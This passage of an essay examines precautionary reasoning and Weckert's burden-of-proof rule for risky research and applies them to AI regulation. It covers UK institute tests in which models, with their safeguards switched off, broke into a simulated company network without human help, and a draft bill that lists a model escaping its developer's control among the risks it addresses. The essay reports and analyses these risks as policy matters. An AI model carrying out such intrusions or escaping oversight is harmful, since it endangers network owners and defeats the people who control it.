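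A precautionary principle can fall between the weak and strong versions. For example, a rule might require employers to limit exposure to a material if animal studies link it to serious lung disease and the limits are affordable. Unlike the weak version in the Rio Declaration, this rule requires action, but it still considers costs, which the strong version does not. It may lead to the same decision as a good cost-benefit analysis, but an official can apply it without estimating how many workers will fall ill.

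### When nobody can describe the danger

The nanotube rule worked because toxicologists had a specific disease in mind and some idea of how the tubes might cause it. Myhr and Myskja (2011) argue in *Precaution or Integrated Responsibility Approach to Nanovaccines in Fish Farming?* that when people know too little to form a plausible hypothesis about how a technology might do harm, one guess may be as good as another, and the real harm may be of a completely different kind. They point out that every version of the principle needs a plausible account of the harm before it can guide action.

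Myhr and Myskja grant that the objection has some force against applying precaution to nanotechnology in general, but not against applying it to their case, in which nanoparticles of a polymer called PLGA carry vaccines into farmed fish. Doctors already use the same polymer in larger pieces, and biologists know a good deal about salmon and the sea. This knowledge is enough to ask whether the nanoparticles persist in the fish or spread into the water. Myhr and Myskja propose a scale on which probable harms call for ordinary risk assessment and plausible harms call for precaution, while speculative harms give no scientific basis for regulation.

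It is hard to say where plausibility begins. Hopster notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls the demand for plausibility the "anti-paranoia requirement". Clarke reports that Gardiner admitted making little progress in separating realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones. UNESCO's version of the principle, which Myhr and Myskja examine, excludes any hypothesis that depends on "radically new and unfamiliar mechanisms and processes".

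That test would probably exclude grey goo, one of the three cases to which Weckert and Moor applied the principle, although a defender could point out that bacteria already copy themselves from the materials around them. It would admit nanoparticles, and also the threat to privacy, since people know how governments and firms use surveillance. But it makes the principle least useful for the newest technologies, whose dangers are the most likely to be unfamiliar. For these, a regulator can reasonably require no more than research and monitoring, which may show that a speculative danger is plausible or give people a reason to stop worrying about it.

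## What Weckert's arguments imply for AI

Weckert's 2001 paper on controlling research in computing and AI does not mention the precautionary principle, but it deals with the same problem of who must prove what before possibly dangerous work goes ahead.

Weckert starts with two computer scientists who wanted restraint. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1970s that some computer applications were "obscene", such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, or replacing people with computers in work that needs respect, understanding and love. He also urged at least the utmost caution with any application that might have irreversible side effects nobody could fully foresee. Bill Joy went further and called for giving up dangerous research, because he thought knowledge alone might make mass destruction possible.

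Weckert finds it hard to make sense of the idea that knowledge could be bad in itself. But he thinks there is a plausible case for forbidding some research, either because people would almost certainly use the results to do harm or because merely knowing the results would make life worse. His example of knowledge that makes life worse comes from AI. If researchers built machines that behaved exactly like humans but obviously had no free will, people would have to see themselves differently, and Weckert wonders whether they could cope.

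This second worry is less serious than harmful use, and it is a weak reason to forbid anything. People also had to change how they saw themselves after Darwin, and most of them adapted.

### Baltimore's case for free research

The biologist David Baltimore argued in 1979 that nobody should impose political limits on basic research. Weckert answers four of his arguments.

Baltimore thought that nobody can predict the results of research well enough to know what to stop, and he called the belief that people can the "Error of Futurism". Weckert admits that prediction is difficult and gives an example that counts against his own position. Weizenbaum had predicted that research on speech recognition would produce nothing useful, but by 2001 speech recognition was an important tool for some disabled computer users. Weckert argues, however, that people often have to act on uncertain predictions,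 and he sees no reason to treat research differently. Baltimore also argued, much as John Stuart Mill had, that free expression produces new ideas and a richer life. Weckert agrees, but he replies that freedom is not the only good and that society already restricts actions likely to harm others.

Baltimore also feared that repression in science would spread and make society more fearful. Weckert points to the rules on experiments with human subjects and on drink-driving, which surely make people less afraid. Finally, Baltimore warned that forbidden knowledge might emerge unexpectedly from other research. Weckert accepts this but says a restriction can still make the discovery less likely.

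These replies show that research has no special exemption from the rules for other dangerous activities, but not that anyone can reliably identify the dangerous research. Weizenbaum's mistake suggests that even an expert may do this badly. Baltimore admitted that his arguments weaken as research gets closer to application. This matters for AI because a company that trains a new model has a research result and something close to a product at the same time.

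### The burden-of-proof rule

Weckert's own rule begins with a presumption in favour of freedom of research, so anyone who wants to restrict research bears the burden of proof. If they make a prima facie case that the research is dangerous, meaning one strong enough to need an answer, the burden passes to its supporters. The research should then not begin or continue until they have made a good case that it is safe.

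Similarly, a building owner can normally let people in without showing that the building is sound, but if an engineer reports cracks in the main supports, the owner has to show that it is sound before anyone goes back inside.

The Wingspread Statement puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponents as soon as there is a threat of harm. Weckert requires critics to make an opening case first, so that the principle does not paralyse most ordinary research. But he first says they must show that the research "will most likely cause harm", and shortly afterwards only that it is "dangerous". A loaded gun in a locked cabinet is dangerous, though it will most likely never hurt anybody. The rule covers far more research if critics only have to show danger. If they have to show that harm is likely, it is much less cautious than the principle Weckert later defended, which covers harms of unknown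 probability.

The rule also sets no minimum for the size of the harm, so almost any harm meets the damage condition in Manson's template. The knowledge condition is ambiguous, and the remedy is always a halt. A halt is a reasonable response to the threat of mass destruction, but it is excessive when the feared harm is that a program will annoy its users.

### Who decides whether the case is good enough?

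Weckert considers four candidates for supervising science, which he takes from the philosopher Marcello Pera: the state, committees of experts, the scientists themselves, and the public. Pera rejected the state as a threat to freedom, the committees because nobody is an expert in ethics, and the scientists because they would serve their own interests. He therefore chose the public. Weckert replies that the public could decide only through endless referendums or through the state. He prefers to leave the decision to scientists and developers and to involve the state only in extreme circumstances, because states have abused their control of science before.

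He supports this preference by appealing to the duty of care, the legal and professional duty to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable injuries. People can breach it without meaning any harm. On Weckert's account, people are accountable for a harm if they caused it, or knowingly allowed it when they could have prevented it, and if they acted freely and either intended it or were careless. Scientists who meet these conditions cannot excuse themselves by saying they only produced the knowledge.

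Pera's worry about self-interest is still a good one, because under self-regulation the people who want to continue would judge both whether there is a case against them and whether their own answer to it is good enough. Weckert thinks self-regulation could work but does not explain how to deal with this conflict of interest. The conflict is worse in a company whose investors expect a product than in a university department. Scientists' judgement would be easier to trust if outsiders could at least make the opening case against continuing, with access to the evidence they need.

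### The December 2026 cyber tests

Outsiders produced evidence of this kind in 2026. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute had not deliberately left any way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed the institute's attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and its fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

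The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore do not show what a member of the public could do with the released version.

Whether this is a prima facie case depends on which of Weckert's two wordings applies. The models are dangerous in the sense that a criminal who got round the safeguards could use them to break into computer systems cheaply and effectively. But the tests do not show that harm is likely, because they did not measure how often people get round the safeguards or how well a real security team would respond.

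The burden of proof matters most for these gaps in the evidence. The lack of evidence about the safeguards favours OpenAI while critics bear the burden, but counts against the company once the burden shifts to it. OpenAI would then have to show, for example, that skilled attackers had tried and failed to defeat the safeguards. It is reasonable to ask this of a company selling such a model, and it is much less than asking for proof that the model will never hurt anyone.

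A halt to the research itself is harder to justify. Nobody could have run these tests before OpenAI built the models, and the same test on GPT-5.6 Sol would have given no warning. Harris and Holm raise the same problem about the modified plants. Weckert's distinction between knowledge and the method of gaining it suggests a partial answer. An attack on a simulated network is a fairly safe method of learning about a dangerous ability. The burden of proof could therefore apply separately to training a model, testing it and releasing it, with each later step allowed only if the evidence from the previous one supports it.

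This works well for release and less well for training. Before training, a developer can only estimate what the model will be able to do, and once the model exists, somebody might steal it.

The duty of care suggests a milder response than a halt. It requires reasonable care whenever injury is foreseeable, even if it is unlikely. After these tests, a developer of similar models could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable. The developer would then owe other people at least strong safeguards and monitoring for misuse, even if no one had made a case for stopping the work.

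### "If we don't do it, somebody else will"

A developer might accept all this and still think it pointless to stop, because a rival would build the same model. Weckert and colleagues examined this argument in a 2016 critique of responsible research and innovation, an approach to research policy that, on one account, requires projects to be desirable for society. They object that "societal desirability" is ambiguous and its scope unclear, since a project may be desirable for one society and bad for the rest of the world. That society has an obvious moral reason to hold back if doing so would leave the world better off. The case is harder when somebody else will carry out the project anyway, because holding back would not have that effect.

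For example, a 2015 article in The Conversation supported a moratorium on new coal production. Many people, including the Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull, opposed the moratorium on the grounds that someone else would supply the coal. If they were right, it would cost Australia jobs and income without helping the climate, and a test of what is desirable for Australia would favour the mines. Weckert and his co-authors conclude that societal desirability lends support to the "somebody else" argument, which is awkward for a policy meant to make research more responsible.

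The argument is weaker than it looks, partly because its premise that rivals will go ahead anyway is often untrue. Three laboratories may each carry on only because they expect the other two to, in which case all three might agree to stop. Even if a rival does go ahead, it may take another year, which companies could use to repair their networks. Weckert's reply to Baltimore, that a restriction can be worthwhile even if it isn't certain to prevent a discovery, also applies here.

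The premise that others will do it anyway may sometimes be true, but a man who loots a shop is still a thief even if others would have emptied it an hour later. Weckert's 2001 conditions for accountability likewise hold someone accountable for a harm they carelessly caused and were free not to cause, with no exception for harms that another person would have caused. Practical Ethics' *‘But it will happen anyway’* (2009) similarly argues that a practice does not stop being wrong because people are going to accept it. The post also considers the reply that a futile campaign wastes moral effort that could have gone into limiting the damage, and grants that limiting the damage may sometimes be the better political strategy. A prediction about what others will do can therefore change what is worth campaigning for, but it does not make the project right.

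Competition is a bigger problem for Weckert's preference for self-regulation. A laboratory that stops on its own bears all the disadvantages of stopping, while its rivals remain free to continue. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website on ethics, reports that many American AI companies voluntarily assured the Biden administration in 2023 that they would take precautions, but that these assurances had "largely melted away" by early 2025, especially after DeepSeek in China announced a new model. A law would bind every company in a country, so none could use domestic rivals as an excuse, though they could still cite foreign ones. Competition is therefore a reason to give the state a larger role than Weckert allowed in 2001.

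### Where the burden falls in two legal texts

Weckert's 2001 paper is older than both texts discussed here, so the comparison applies his rule to them but does not report his view of them.

In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the conditions that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court a model met before blocking it. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

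Weckert might have approved of parts of this draft. Its thresholds let the state act only in fairly extreme circumstances, and the need for a court order makes abuse harder. But the department would always bear the burden of proof, even after independent evaluators had reported an imminent risk. The evaluators would check the models and send such reports to the department within 72 hours, and under Weckert's rule a report would be an obvious prima facie case for the developer to answer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

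The UK results would probably not be enough to block a model under the draft. They concern cyberattacks, which are on the list. But a test with the safeguards off and nobody defending the network does not show that a billion-dollar attack is imminent, and the gaps in the evidence would count in the developer's favour.

The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Hashim quotes, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Sunstein criticises supporters of precaution for the opposite omission, neglecting the harm of restricting a technology.

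Critics also objected that Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they check, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. A rival bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes standards or licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If he is right, few of them would make a prima facie case against a client. Anthropic has promised to revise the wording that overrides some state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft leaves out some of what the company would like to see in law.

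The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. The 2021 draft, as Botes (2023) describes it in *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty*, had three tiers. It banned systems with unacceptable risks, imposed extensive technical, monitoring and transparency duties on high-risk systems, and encouraged makers of low-risk systems to adopt voluntary codes. In Weckert's terms, legislators accept a prima facie case against a whole class of systems in advance. Each developer in that class then has duties to meet before going ahead, even if no critic has proved anything about its particular product. This only approximates Weckert's rule, because a developer can comply with the duties without making a good case that its system is safe. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties, so the burden has not yet shifted in practice.

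Botes complains that the draft's definition of AI was so broad that it might cover a pocket calculator, which could slow harmless technologies. But the tiers would presumably have exempted calculators, since nobody considers them high-risk. Botes is more persuasive about speed. Legislation takes years, and Botes prefers the precautionary principle partly because it lets officials act promptly while the science is uncertain. The UK institute's hardest network had not been built in April 2026 and had been beaten by December, less time than most bills take to become law.

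### What delay would cost

Critics of precaution for AI make a good argument that people would lose benefits. Ethics Unwrapped, drawing on Sunstein, cites vaccine development and the prediction of protein structures, where AI has already helped. Slowing AI down would delay further benefits, perhaps including cures for cancer. The website concludes that at present nobody can judge whether AI's harms would be worse than the loss of its benefits, and that the precautionary principle probably gives little help.

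The argument is especially strong against Weckert's 2001 rule. Once the burden of proof has passed to a project's supporters, they have to show that it is safe, and the rule has no provision for citing its benefits instead. An AI model also has many uses, so if the whole model has to wait until its developer has answered the case about cyberattacks, medical researchers have to wait too, and their patients are in the same position as those waiting for the untested drug.

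But if nobody can say which would be worse, that is no more a reason to carry on than to stop. The dangers have also become less uncertain in at least one area. In early 2025, Ethics Unwrapped doubted that people knew enough about AI's dangers to trigger the principle, but the UK tests have since provided direct evidence about cyberattacks.

A narrower restriction would often preserve most of the benefits. A developer could let biologists use a model while blocking requests to attack networks, much as a factory can handle nanotubes with good ventilation. The developer would then only have to show that the block works, which is far easier than showing that the whole model is safe. If the block keeps failing, the developer can no longer offer the medical benefits without the danger, and somebody has to weigh the two. Weckert's rule determines who must produce the evidence for that decision,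 but not how much danger the benefits would justify.
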